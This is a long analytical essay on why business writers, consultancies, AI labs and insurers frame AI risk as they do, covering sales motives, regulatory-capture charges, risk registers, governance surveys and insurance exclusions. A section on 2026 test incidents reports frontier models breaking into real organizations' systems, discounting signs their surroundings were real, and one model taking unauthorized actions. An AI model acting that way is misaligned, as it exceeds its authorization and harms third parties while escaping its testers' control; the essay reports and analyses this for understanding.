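| They avoid frightening buyers | A company sounds calmer in its marketing than in its legal filings |
| They write about what a manager can act on | A danger gets more attention once customers can do something about it |
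| They copy one another | Lists grow alike, even at firms with different products |
| They think existential risk is unlikely | Writers say the same in private and can give reasons |

Many of these predictions overlap. For instance, Anthropic's sales material is more cheerful than its prospectus. Fear of scaring customers could explain this, but the two would differ anyway because the law requires a prospectus, but not an advertisement, to describe dangers.

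### Selling the remedy

Consultancies have a commercial motive. Van Beek (2026), in *A Hybrid Management Consulting Business Model*, lists conflicts of interest among the reasons clients trust the profession less than they used to. Van Beek, who has worked in consulting since 1983, says that consultants often recommend what benefits their own firms, such as advising a client to go digital and then selling them the work. Firms rarely answer for the results, partly because clients struggle to measure them.

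AI governance suits consulting firms. Consultants traditionally charge by the hour or day, so they earn more from a problem that needs constant supervision than from one a client can fix once, and companies never finish monitoring their AI systems. AI also threatens to replace the analysis that junior consultants have traditionally done. Van Beek expects consulting work to shift towards judgment, governance and implementation, which gives firms another reason to tell clients that AI needs governing.

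Van Beek gives examples of conflicts of interest, none of which concerns advice about AI risk, and doesn't measure how common such conflicts are. Even when people have a motive, it may have little effect on what they write.

### Matching IBM's ten dangers with its products

If IBM chose the ten dangers on its list to suit its products, it should offer remedies for most of them.

| Danger on the list | What IBM sells | Match |
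|---|---|---|
| Bias | watsonx.governance, which monitors models for bias | Good |
| Cyberattacks | Guardium security software and security consulting | Good |
| Data privacy | Guardium, which finds and protects sensitive data | Good |
| Environmental damage | Envizi, which tracks a company's emissions | Partial |
| Existential risk | Nothing | None |
| Intellectual property | A promise to defend customers against some claims over IBM's own models | Partial |
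| Job losses | Consulting on retraining staff | Partial |
| Lack of accountability | watsonx.governance, which keeps records about each model | Good |
| Lack of explainability | watsonx.governance, which helps explain a model's results | Good |
| Misinformation | Software that flags a model's invented answers | Partial |

IBM sells a fairly direct remedy for five of the dangers and a partial one for four more. For example, its Envizi software measures a company's carbon emissions but doesn't make training a model cleaner, and software that catches a chatbot's mistakes won't stop a robocall that imitates the president. Existential risk is the only danger for which IBM sells no product, and IBM's advice on it is the vaguest.

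That match is weaker evidence for the sales explanation than it looks, because the list would probably match IBM's products even if nobody there had thought about sales. IBM builds products for problems its customers can do something about, so an honest list of such problems would look much the same. The company also sells so many kinds of software and consulting that few business problems are unrelated to something it sells.

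How much the match should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

strength of the evidence = P(match if IBM picks risks it can sell against) ÷ P(match if IBM picks risks customers can act on)

Suppose the two probabilities are 95 and 85 percent, a ratio of about 1.1. These figures are guesses for illustration. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would, after seeing the match, raise the probability of the sales explanation only from 50 percent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 percent.

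Some details of IBM's list count against the sales explanation. IBM spends more words on existential risk than on bias or cyberattacks, although it sells remedies only for the last two. It also tells readers how much carbon training one language model can emit, which is an awkward fact for a company that sells AI.

People who aren't selling a remedy also focus on everyday harms. The international news coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied rarely mentioned existential risk. Newspapers don't sell governance software, so the commercial motive can't be the whole explanation.

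A better test would follow many companies over time. If companies choose which risks to mention based on what they sell, a company that launches software for stopping runaway agents should start warning about them at about the same time, and more than similar companies without such a product. IBM did begin to warn about control as it moved into agents, but agents were also becoming more common and more capable, so IBM's history alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

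### The kind of fear that sells

Some investors worry that public fear of AI is bad for business. On a podcast in August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei for making the public more hostile to AI (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Baker said this hostility had fed opposition to data centers and was making business harder for AI companies, and he asked Amodei to present a more positive image. Amodei replied that people distrusted AI companies mainly because the companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, such as curing cancer.

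Yet business writers often deliberately frighten their readers with warnings such as "Adopt AI or die." The theory of *management fashion* helps explain why such warnings are popular while warnings about human extinction are not.

In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief that a certain technique is at the forefront of progress. Consultancies, management gurus, business media and business schools compete to create these beliefs. They look for signs of what managers want, choose a technique that might meet that demand, then write and spread the case for it.

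To make the case for a technique, writers identify a gap between how a company performs and how it should perform, then present the technique as the best way to close it. Abrahamson says some writers "attempt to frighten managers" with the prospect of ruin if they ignore the gap, and tempt them with stardom if they attend to it. Others rely on careful research.

Deloitte's report on AI agents follows this pattern. It warns executives that governance is lagging behind the use of agents, then explains what a good governance system should include. Extinction is much harder to use in this way because no single company can solve the problem. A consultant can offer to help a retailer govern its agents, but has no comparable offer for preventing extinction. These writers are willing to use fear, but they prefer to raise risks that their readers can do something about.

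Fashion could also explain why so many lists of AI risks look alike. When nobody can easily tell which methods work, managers still have to look rational to investors and others whose support they need. Abrahamson argues that they do this by using techniques those people already consider rational. Directors can easily see that a company has an AI committee, even though few of them can judge whether an AI model is safe.

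The best-known example in the article is the *quality circle*, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve a product. By one estimate, 90 percent of the 500 largest US companies adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80 percent of the adopters in that group had dropped them by 1987. The number of articles on the subject rose and fell just as quickly.

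If responsible AI is a fashion of this kind, writers should lose interest within a few years even if AI systems keep failing, but it is too early to check. Warnings in annual reports have spread as quickly as a fashion would. However, AI has also spread quickly, and companies with similar systems would report similar problems even without copying each other's filings.

An idea can be a fashion and still be useful. Abrahamson thinks managers often adopt fashions in response to real problems caused by technical or economic change. When some readers took the article as an attack on consultants, he answered in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996) that fashions deserve serious attention because psychology is only part of the explanation. *Management knowledge in the mirror* adds that research on management fashion itself became fashionable, and that many of the researchers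 don't apply the criticism to their own judgments.

### What managers can use, and what writers believe

Writers' wish to be useful to their readers explains much of the focus on everyday risk, without assuming cynical motives. As this explanation predicts, they said more about controlling AI once their readers were running agents. It explains less well why most explainers leave out the few things customers can do about existential risk, such as asking a developer for its safety tests.

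Many writers probably also think that extinction is unlikely. Krishna and Smolinski of IBM have publicly dismissed such fears, and most of the chief executives polled at Yale in 2023 said AI could never destroy humanity. People who believed that AI might kill everyone would be less likely to take a job selling it, so companies may end up with writers who doubt the risk without asking anyone to hide a fear. An anonymous survey of the writers could test this, but none seems to have been published.

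Most of the emphasis on everyday harms could come from writers trying to be useful to companies and sincerely doubting existential risk. The commercial motive better explains why the texts end with an invitation to book a product demonstration, since neither usefulness nor doubt requires one.

### Is a warning a form of advertising?

Frontier AI labs tell the public that their products might kill everyone, which few industries do. One theory is that the warning is a boast, since an AI system powerful enough to take over the world could presumably also do routine office work, such as processing invoices.

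People who criticize such warnings often call them *criti-hype*, a word the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's article and explained that writers of criti-hype exaggerate the harm an invention might do, and so echo its promoters' hype.

Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* takes an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg supposedly offers Meta's investors. The "ray" is the inflated claim that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who accepts this claim and warns the public about it makes the technology sound just as impressive as Zuckerberg does.

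Vinsel was complaining about critics rather than companies that criticize themselves. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he wrote in 2024 that scholars who denounce the damage done by technology often study the latest hyped inventions instead of the widely used ones that are already hurting people. So his term applies to some people who study present harms as well as to some who warn about extinction.

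If labs warn of catastrophe to advertise, the warnings should please investors and customers and focus on the models' power rather than the labs' failures. The evidence is mixed. According to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, the company's emphasis on safety is helping it win over large businesses. But safety is an ordinary selling point, as it is for cars. A bank may choose Anthropic's models because it expects fewer leaks and errors, without caring what the company thinks about extinction. Baker's complaint suggests that some investors would rather not hear about it.

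Some warnings also make poor advertisements, because buyers may be attracted by a claim that a product is powerful but probably not by an admission that the company has no plan for controlling its successors. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, skeptics suspected a stunt to promote the coming share sale. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, then said publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought the risk from current models was low. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that banks preparing a share sale work hard to prevent such headlines.

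This is a good argument that Anthropic didn't stage that week, but a weaker one against the broader theory, because a company can benefit from years of general warnings and still be embarrassed by a specific one.

One announcement can also report an expensive precaution and make a company's models look powerful. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of its AI training for two weeks and was keeping some of its largest training runs on hold while it added safety controls. It said it was also adding the controls because its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety rules. Leaving computers idle is very expensive, which suggests that OpenAI took the danger seriously. But by describing the risk, OpenAI also advertised Astra to anyone looking for the most capable model.

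### The charge of regulatory capture

The other common accusation is that labs spread fear to obtain rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Andreessen (2023), whose firm invests in technology startups, described the supporters of AI regulation as "Baptists and bootleggers". The phrase comes from American bans on selling alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold it illegally. He cast large technology companies as the bootleggers and accused them of wanting "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Fudzilla (2023) quoted that accusation and noted his own investments in AI. A month after making it, he told a podcast that big companies wanted rules requiring "fleets of lawyers" (Fortune, 2023).

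Under this theory, supporters of regulation can be sincere. Andreessen's firm, a16z, says that the idealists among them believe they are protecting the public, while the opportunists are knowingly protecting their market share. The firm says this is why it built its own political program. It therefore has a commercial interest in opposing rules, the same kind of interest it accuses large labs of having in supporting them.

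David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the charge on October 14, 2025. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes Clark comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in the same post he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

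Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California bill that required the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. The bill exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic had annualized revenue of $7 billion, so the rules would apply to it. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

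The exemption is a strong reply to the claim that SB 53 was designed to crush startups, but a weaker one to the subtler charge that the law helps Anthropic by burdening its direct competitors more, since Anthropic already had published safety rules to build on. OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks too, though, so any such advantage was probably small.

The other leading labs did not welcome the bill, as they should have if warnings about extinction were an industry plan to win burdensome regulation. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it openly, and mentioned reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters. According to AI News, OpenAI's head of global affairs had urged California's governor not to adopt rules that might drive startups out of the state, though his letter did not name the bill. Altman had signed the statement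 on extinction two years earlier, but his company's conduct looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation than a campaign for it.

Anthropic's record on an earlier California bill fits neither the heroic nor the cynical story well. SB 1047 would have required safety tests for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop. In August 2024, after helping to get the bill amended, Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He later told KQED that he had feared the required tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. A company that wanted the highest possible barrier would have had little reason to object to strict tests. Anthropic's behavior is consistent with wanting rules it could comfortably live with, or with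 honestly thinking the tests were badly designed.

The quarrel resumed in August 2026 with the dispute between Baker and Amodei. Amodei replied to Baker that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the largest companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then said that an AI regulator would be like the DMV, the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses, and would slow American companies while China's carried on. Kahn, a Fortune editor, mostly took Amodei's side. He accepted that large firms can comply with rules more cheaply but pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is imperfect, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, but it shows that regulation and competition can coexist.

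In October, Sacks raised a more specific objection, to a federal bill he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system. Sacks said this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

He has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing fell by half every two years, a training run that costs $20 million today would cost $5 million in four years, and many more companies could afford to cross the threshold. Lawmakers could solve most of this problem by adding an exemption based on revenue, like California's, or by raising the threshold over time. The objection is useful because people can check it against the text of the bill, whatever they believe about Anthropic's motives.

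Sacks has also challenged the labs to prove they mean what they say. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather let people sue AI companies for the harm they cause than have the government approve models in advance. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

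The challenge is partly fair, because a lab that thinks its work may kill everyone should be willing to give up some revenue to reduce the risk. But a lab that slows down alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead, which is why Amodei wants rules that apply to all labs. Lawsuits can discourage harms that a company could afford to pay for, but a company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from owing $10 trillion than from owing $1 trillion, and nobody could collect after an extinction.

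### People who share the fear but not the profits

Some people at the labs may warn about extinction simply because they think it could happen. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha considers the theory that Amodei is protecting his market position, but writes "I don't buy it" and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what is coming. This is Ojha's impression of Amodei's character, and readers who trust Amodei less will form a different one.

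History suggests that commercial interest doesn't fully explain the fear of AI. Turing and Wiener worried about losing control of machines decades before anyone could profit from saying so. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Stuart Russell, a university professor, has warned about the danger for years. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further than any lab by calling for an end to the race to superintelligence, which would destroy much of the labs' value. If the fear existed only because it was good for AI companies, it should be weakest among people who want to shut down those companies' main projects.

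These people have interests too. Professors need grants and sell books, and a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction would lose its donors if the danger went away. Their views also aren't independent of one another, because many of them have read the same arguments and some have influenced the founders of the labs. They do show that a person can come to fear AI without owning shares in an AI company. But other experts with just as little to gain think the danger is remote, so having little to gain doesn't settle who is right.

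Sincerity and self-interest can also support each other. A company that recruits people who worry about extinction will employ many sincere people, and their sincerity can help its reputation. Someone whose fortune depends on building AI may find it easy to believe, honestly but perhaps wrongly, that the world is safer if careful people build it first.

Someone who gains from a claim can still be right. A dentist who earns money from fillings may have found a real cavity. If the dentist would recommend a filling whatever the state of the tooth, the recommendation isn't evidence of a cavity, but there may still be one, and the patient can ask to see the X-ray. Similarly, a warning from a lab that would warn of catastrophe in any case isn't evidence of danger, though the danger may be real. The same is true of an investor who would always call the warnings a panic and a vendor who would always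 recommend governance. Readers have to look at the arguments and the test results instead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that a slower race could help the company in front. Even supposing that Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf thinks it is a mistake to entrust him with so much power over what happens next.

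## What companies do about AI risk

Even managers who believe every warning about AI have to decide which dangers to spend money on addressing. Companies often use a risk register to help them decide, and the arithmetic behind it gives some dangers higher priority than others, regardless of which warnings the managers have read.

### How a risk register sorts dangers

Imagine a company worth $10 billion that buys its AI from others. All the numbers in its register are invented.

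| Danger | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Effect of the best control | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives customers wrong answers | 30% | $5 million | $1.5 million | Halves the likelihood | $0.75 million |
| The company's own agent makes an unauthorized payment | 2% | $50 million | $1 million | Removes 80% of the risk | $0.8 million |
| Someone else's model causes a catastrophe | 0.1% | $10 billion, the company's whole value | $10 million | No control available | $0 |

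The expected loss is the likelihood of a loss multiplied by its size. A control is worth buying if it costs less than it saves, so the company would pay up to $0.75 million a year for a more accurate chatbot and up to $0.8 million to restrict the agent. The catastrophe has by far the largest expected loss, but the company would pay nothing to prevent it because nothing the company owns affects another firm's model.

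More alarming commentary wouldn't change this. If a report persuaded the manager to raise the estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent, the expected loss would rise to $100 million, but the saving would still be zero. The report could change the company's spending only if it also identified something the company could do. Commentary has more influence on decisions about the agent, because few companies have enough experience to know how often agents go wrong. A manager who put the chance of an unauthorized payment at 1 percent instead of 2 would value the control at only $0.4 million and might fix the chatbot first.

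Even if every company reasons this way correctly, society can end up badly protected. Suppose there are 1,000 such companies, and a program of independent safety tests would cost $200 million a year and cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.09 percent. Each company would gain 0.01 percent of $10 billion, or $1 million. Together they would gain $1 billion, five times the cost, but no company alone would spend $200 million to gain $1 million. They could split the cost at $200,000 each, but each would do better if the others paid. Economists call this a *collective action problem*, and governments often solve such problems with taxes or rules.

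The register also understates the catastrophe, because the loss stops at $10 billion however many people die.

Companies have slightly more control than "no control available" implies, because they can refuse to buy from a developer that won't show its safety tests. Customers have little influence individually but could have a lot if many made the same demand. Purchasing requirements are therefore one of the few ways ordinary business practice could affect existential risk.

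### What companies report doing

McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026 for its AI Trust Maturity Survey. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey scored their answers on four levels, from basic practices to a comprehensive program, in five areas: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and control of AI agents.

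The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Only about 30 percent of organizations reached level three in strategy, governance or control of agents, the areas that matter most when an AI system acts on its own.

The rise of 0.3 is hard to interpret. The previous edition, McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, surveyed more than 750 leaders and used four areas rather than five. The new area is control of agents. Companies score poorly on it, so adding it probably held the average down. A different mix of respondents could also have raised or lowered the average.

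Respondents most often rated inaccuracy (74 percent) and cybersecurity (72 percent) as highly relevant risks. For almost every risk, fewer organizations were working on it than considered it relevant. The shortfall was especially large for intellectual property and personal privacy, even though these are among the everyday harms that business writers discuss most. Nearly 60 percent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main obstacle to action.

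About 8 percent of organizations reported an AI incident, the same as the year before. But in McKinsey's 2025 *State of AI* survey, about half of respondents at organizations using AI had seen at least one negative consequence. Respondents probably call a problem an "incident" only if it is serious enough to need a formal response. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so the true rate could be higher.

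McKinsey found that organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, against 1.8 for those without one. This comparison is partly circular, because McKinsey's score includes governance, and naming an owner is part of governance. McKinsey also reports that organizations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to earn substantial profits from AI. Large, successful companies can more easily afford that, so the profits may have come before the spending.

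KPMG asked more directly about limits on agents in a 2026 survey of senior leaders at large corporations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, three-quarters worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risks of AI tools. More than half of the organizations were already deploying agents, but only 43 percent had identified high-risk uses in which they would not let an agent act alone. The share confident in managing the risks was 20 percent among organizations still experimenting with AI and 49 percent among the most advanced. The advanced group may have better controls or may have grown used to the technology.

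Nearly 60 percent of respondents said they planned to have employees validate each of their agents' outputs. This would be a strong safeguard if they could keep it up. If an agent produces 1,000 outputs a day, checking them at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours and use up much of the labor the agent was meant to save. Companies will be tempted to check only a sample, or to approve outputs without reading them.

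Many companies are also using AI agents they don't fully trust. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90 percent said agents played some part in their organization's decisions, but only 66 percent said they trusted such systems.

### Boards and standards

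Large companies increasingly tell investors that their directors oversee AI. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* examined the filings of 80 companies in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. By July 2025, 48 percent mentioned AI when describing how the board oversees risk, up from 16 percent the year before. Forty percent had assigned AI oversight to at least one board committee, up from 11 percent.

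Fewer companies described what this oversight involved. Only 25 percent disclosed any framework, principles or guidelines for using AI responsibly, while 31 percent said they had considered AI when setting executives' pay. EY doesn't say whether the executives earned more for controlling AI or for introducing it quickly, and the two incentives could conflict.

Few directors seem to know much about AI. The Conference Board found in April 2026 that disclosed AI expertise among directors of S&P 500 companies had risen only from 1.5 percent in 2021 to 2.7 percent in 2025. EY found that 35 percent of companies cite AI in at least one director's biography. The Conference Board's release is unclear on whether it counts directors or companies, and the two findings conflict only if it counts companies. If 2.7 percent of directors are experts, up to 30 percent of boards could have one, because a typical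 large US board has about 11 members.

A board can ask good questions about AI without having an expert. But of the 130 executives The Conference Board surveyed, only 23 percent called their board highly fluent in AI, and 25 percent said it had little or no fluency. *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits*, from the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, found that 11 percent of boards met the firm's own standard for strong oversight, though firms that train and advise boards have a reason to set that standard high.

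Companies also use outside rules to shape their governance. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) reports that 70 percent of companies in The Conference Board's survey aligned their governance with the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Fifty-three percent used the European Union's AI Act, and 51 percent used new US state laws.

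In its voluntary framework, NIST asks organizations to assign responsibilities, identify how a system could cause harm, measure the risks and deal with them in order of priority. If a system presents catastrophic risks, NIST says its developers and users should safely stop developing and using it until they can manage those risks. Most of these companies follow the framework, but a company can say it is "aligned" without any outside check, and few companies that buy a chatbot will conclude that the passage on catastrophic risks applies to them.

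ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, is easier to check because an independent auditor can certify that a company meets it. A certificate shows that the company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews, but not that any particular model is safe. The standard wasn't among the three frameworks that companies in the survey named most often.

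In Morrison's summary, companies are weakest in what they require of others. Sixty-three percent have company-wide AI principles, but they apply them mainly through internal risk procedures, staff training and system design rather than through standards for suppliers. This approach makes sense for risks such as a faulty chatbot or a careless employee, but it leaves unused one of the few ways customers can influence the developers of the most powerful models.

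### What insurers will cover

Insurers can influence companies in ways that consultants can't, because they can raise premiums, refuse to cover a risk, or ask for evidence of controls before renewing a policy. A company that ignores its insurer may have to pay for the next accident itself.

Many older insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI. If a chatbot defames someone, the company may be able to claim under an ordinary liability policy because nobody thought to exclude it. Insurers call this *silent* coverage. The law firm Fenwick compares it to the early days of cyber insurance, when insurers found that policies written for other purposes exposed them to hacking claims. They responded with exclusions and then with separate cyber policies.

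In January 2026 the analytics company Verisk released three standard exclusions for generative AI through its Insurance Services Office. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), insurers can add them to general liability policies to exclude bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. The insurer Berkley had already introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and cover professional mistakes. It applies to almost any use of AI, including a company's failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else.

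Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition could cover much of today's office software, so an insurer and a customer may disagree about whether an accident "arose out of" AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret the exclusions.

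An insurance exclusion can make a company more careful. In the imaginary register, suppose an insurer would cover $40 million of the $50 million lost in an unauthorized payment. The company's own expected loss would be $0.2 million a year, and restricting the agent would reduce it by $0.16 million. If the insurer stopped covering such losses, the same control would save the company $0.8 million a year, five times as much.

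This works only if companies notice that they have lost cover. In November, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally said that most companies hadn't bought AI-specific policies and that insurers were removing AI from existing policies faster than they were adding it. Her new company aims to give insurers the evidence to price AI risk, so she has an interest in describing a gap in the market. But it is plausible that companies miss these exclusions, since customers often don't read the small print.

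Some insurers limit coverage instead of removing it. In April, according to Life Insurance International, the Financial Times saw documents from Beazley and QBE that would cap payments for specified AI losses at about 10 percent of a policy's value. Beazley said it was still developing the changes and had not added them to any active policy. QBE denied that it was retreating from AI risks.

Companies can also now buy separate AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million, with some annual premiums as low as a few hundred dollars. The highest limit would just cover the payment in the imaginary register, but only half a percent of the $10 billion lost in the catastrophe. Insurers are especially wary of *aggregation*, in which one event causes claims from many customers at once. A single fault in a model that thousands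 of companies depend on could cause this, so insurance protects companies least against the dangers that would affect the most people.

### The 2026 test incidents

Companies and insurers were already debating these questions when several frontier labs disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Anthropic then checked its own tests and announced on July 30 that three models had compromised systems at three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It later disclosed another case. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents involving their models in August and September.

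In the Anthropic tests, models tried to break into a practice system. Anthropic says it told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public products, which is normal in tests of this kind. Anthropic still judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had given the model internet access on purpose, and the model then took unauthorized actions.

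Observers disagreed about which kind of risk these incidents showed. In *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, Ortutay (2026) reports that critics of the industry blamed many of them on poor security at the labs, while others feared that agents could break away and pursue their own goals.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, adds that the three labs reportedly used the same outside company for the tests, an example of how a fault can spread through a shared supplier. Nobody reported serious damage, but Burns & Wilcox's *Claude AI Models Breach 3 Organizations During Testing* notes that two of the organizations hadn't detected the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Companies that count AI incidents from their own records may therefore be missing some of the most worrying ones.

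### What changed afterwards

The AI labs are best placed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe because they control the models, and they changed some of their practices. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that by late August, labs and security firms were reconsidering how they test advanced models. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Ortutay reports that OpenAI delayed a new model in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, which is costlier than publishing a new policy.

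Advisers responded within days. On August 7, SUCCESS's *How to Vet an AI Vendor After 3 Frontier AI Failures* (2026) told business leaders to examine their AI suppliers more closely. The law firm Morgan Lewis gave more detailed advice in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026). It suggested that companies check whether their insurance pays only when an outsider attacks, someone acts maliciously, or someone uses stolen credentials, because an AI agent might cause the same damage with a password the company gave it. The firm also told clients to keep logs of each agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and any human approvals, so that they can show what happened.

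The advice covers liability more fully than prevention. Still, a company that records what its agents may do, and what they actually do, will find it easier to notice an agent exceeding its instructions. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* points out that the law treats agents as tools and attributes their actions to their owners, which also gives companies a strong legal reason to keep these records.

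The insurance broker Acrisure London Wholesale also responded to the Hugging Face incident, according to Virima's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Cyber Insurance*, a blog post from a software vendor. Acrisure called the incident evidence of "the impact these tools can have when they go ..." and told brokers to discuss AI governance with customers before their policies came up for renewal. This is one of the clearest reported links between an incident and a new demand on ordinary companies, though discussing governance with a broker doesn't mean a company has adopted a new control.

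Cyber insurers were generally clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report carried on August 27 by Carrier Management (2026). The report was based on interviews with eight executives at major companies and with analysts. QBE said it treated AI as a "risk amplifier", not a fundamentally new cyber risk. Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions for a fault that affects many customers at once, or for an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

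Kenneally's account in November sounds gloomier than the Reuters report, but both can be right. The Reuters report is about cyber policies, while Verisk's exclusions are for general liability policies. Insurers could be clarifying their cyber policies while removing AI from their general liability policies.

This process began before the incidents. Verisk's exclusions took effect six months before Anthropic's disclosure, and Berkley's are older. In April, *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) reported that insurers were already reviewing their policies because Anthropic's Mythos model could find software weaknesses so quickly. The summer's events probably shifted insurers' attention from people who use AI to attack towards AI agents that attack without being told to.

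The best evidence about buyers comes from China. *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了* (张, 2026), an October article on the business site Huxiu, cites a survey by the research firm Gartner of what companies require when they invite bids for AI systems. Eight percent now ask for a report on *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. According to the article, customers also want limits on what a model can access, a record of everything it does, and controls that it cannot switch off.

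A fivefold rise in a year is striking, and this kind of demand on suppliers was mostly missing from The Conference Board's survey. But 92 percent of buyers still don't ask, the rise may have begun before the summer, and the figure is second-hand. A buyer who receives a red-teaming report also has to understand it and be willing to reject a supplier because of it.

### Why companies act

Judging by cybersecurity, regulation has the clearest record of changing what companies report. In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires public companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk, who oversees it and whether they use outside experts. The requirement applied to financial years ending on or after December 15, 2023. EY's figures show what large companies disclosed before and after the rule.

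| Disclosed about cybersecurity | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Does the rule ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an independent outside adviser | 23% | 43% | 99% | Yes |
| How managers report to the board | 66% | 84% | 100% | Yes |
| Alignment with an outside standard | 11% | 30% | 73% | Not by name |
| Cybersecurity insurance | 16% | 27% | 31% | No |
| Cybersecurity as a factor in executives' pay | 9% | 10% | 10% | No |

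The 2023 figures cover reports that companies filed before the rule took effect. Disclosures that the rule requires became almost universal, while the share of companies mentioning executives' pay didn't change. Some companies surely had outside advisers all along and only later began to say so, so the figures are stronger evidence about disclosure than about security. AI has no similar rule, so companies' disclosures about overseeing it are still largely voluntary.

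AI laws have a less certain effect. About half of the companies in The Conference Board's survey used the EU's AI Act or US state laws as a guide, but only 9 percent called themselves very prepared to comply with AI regulation. McKinsey found that respondents considered some regulatory frameworks less influential than before, and that companies increasingly saw trustworthy AI as good for business. Even respondents who sincerely believe this could do less if the laws disappeared.

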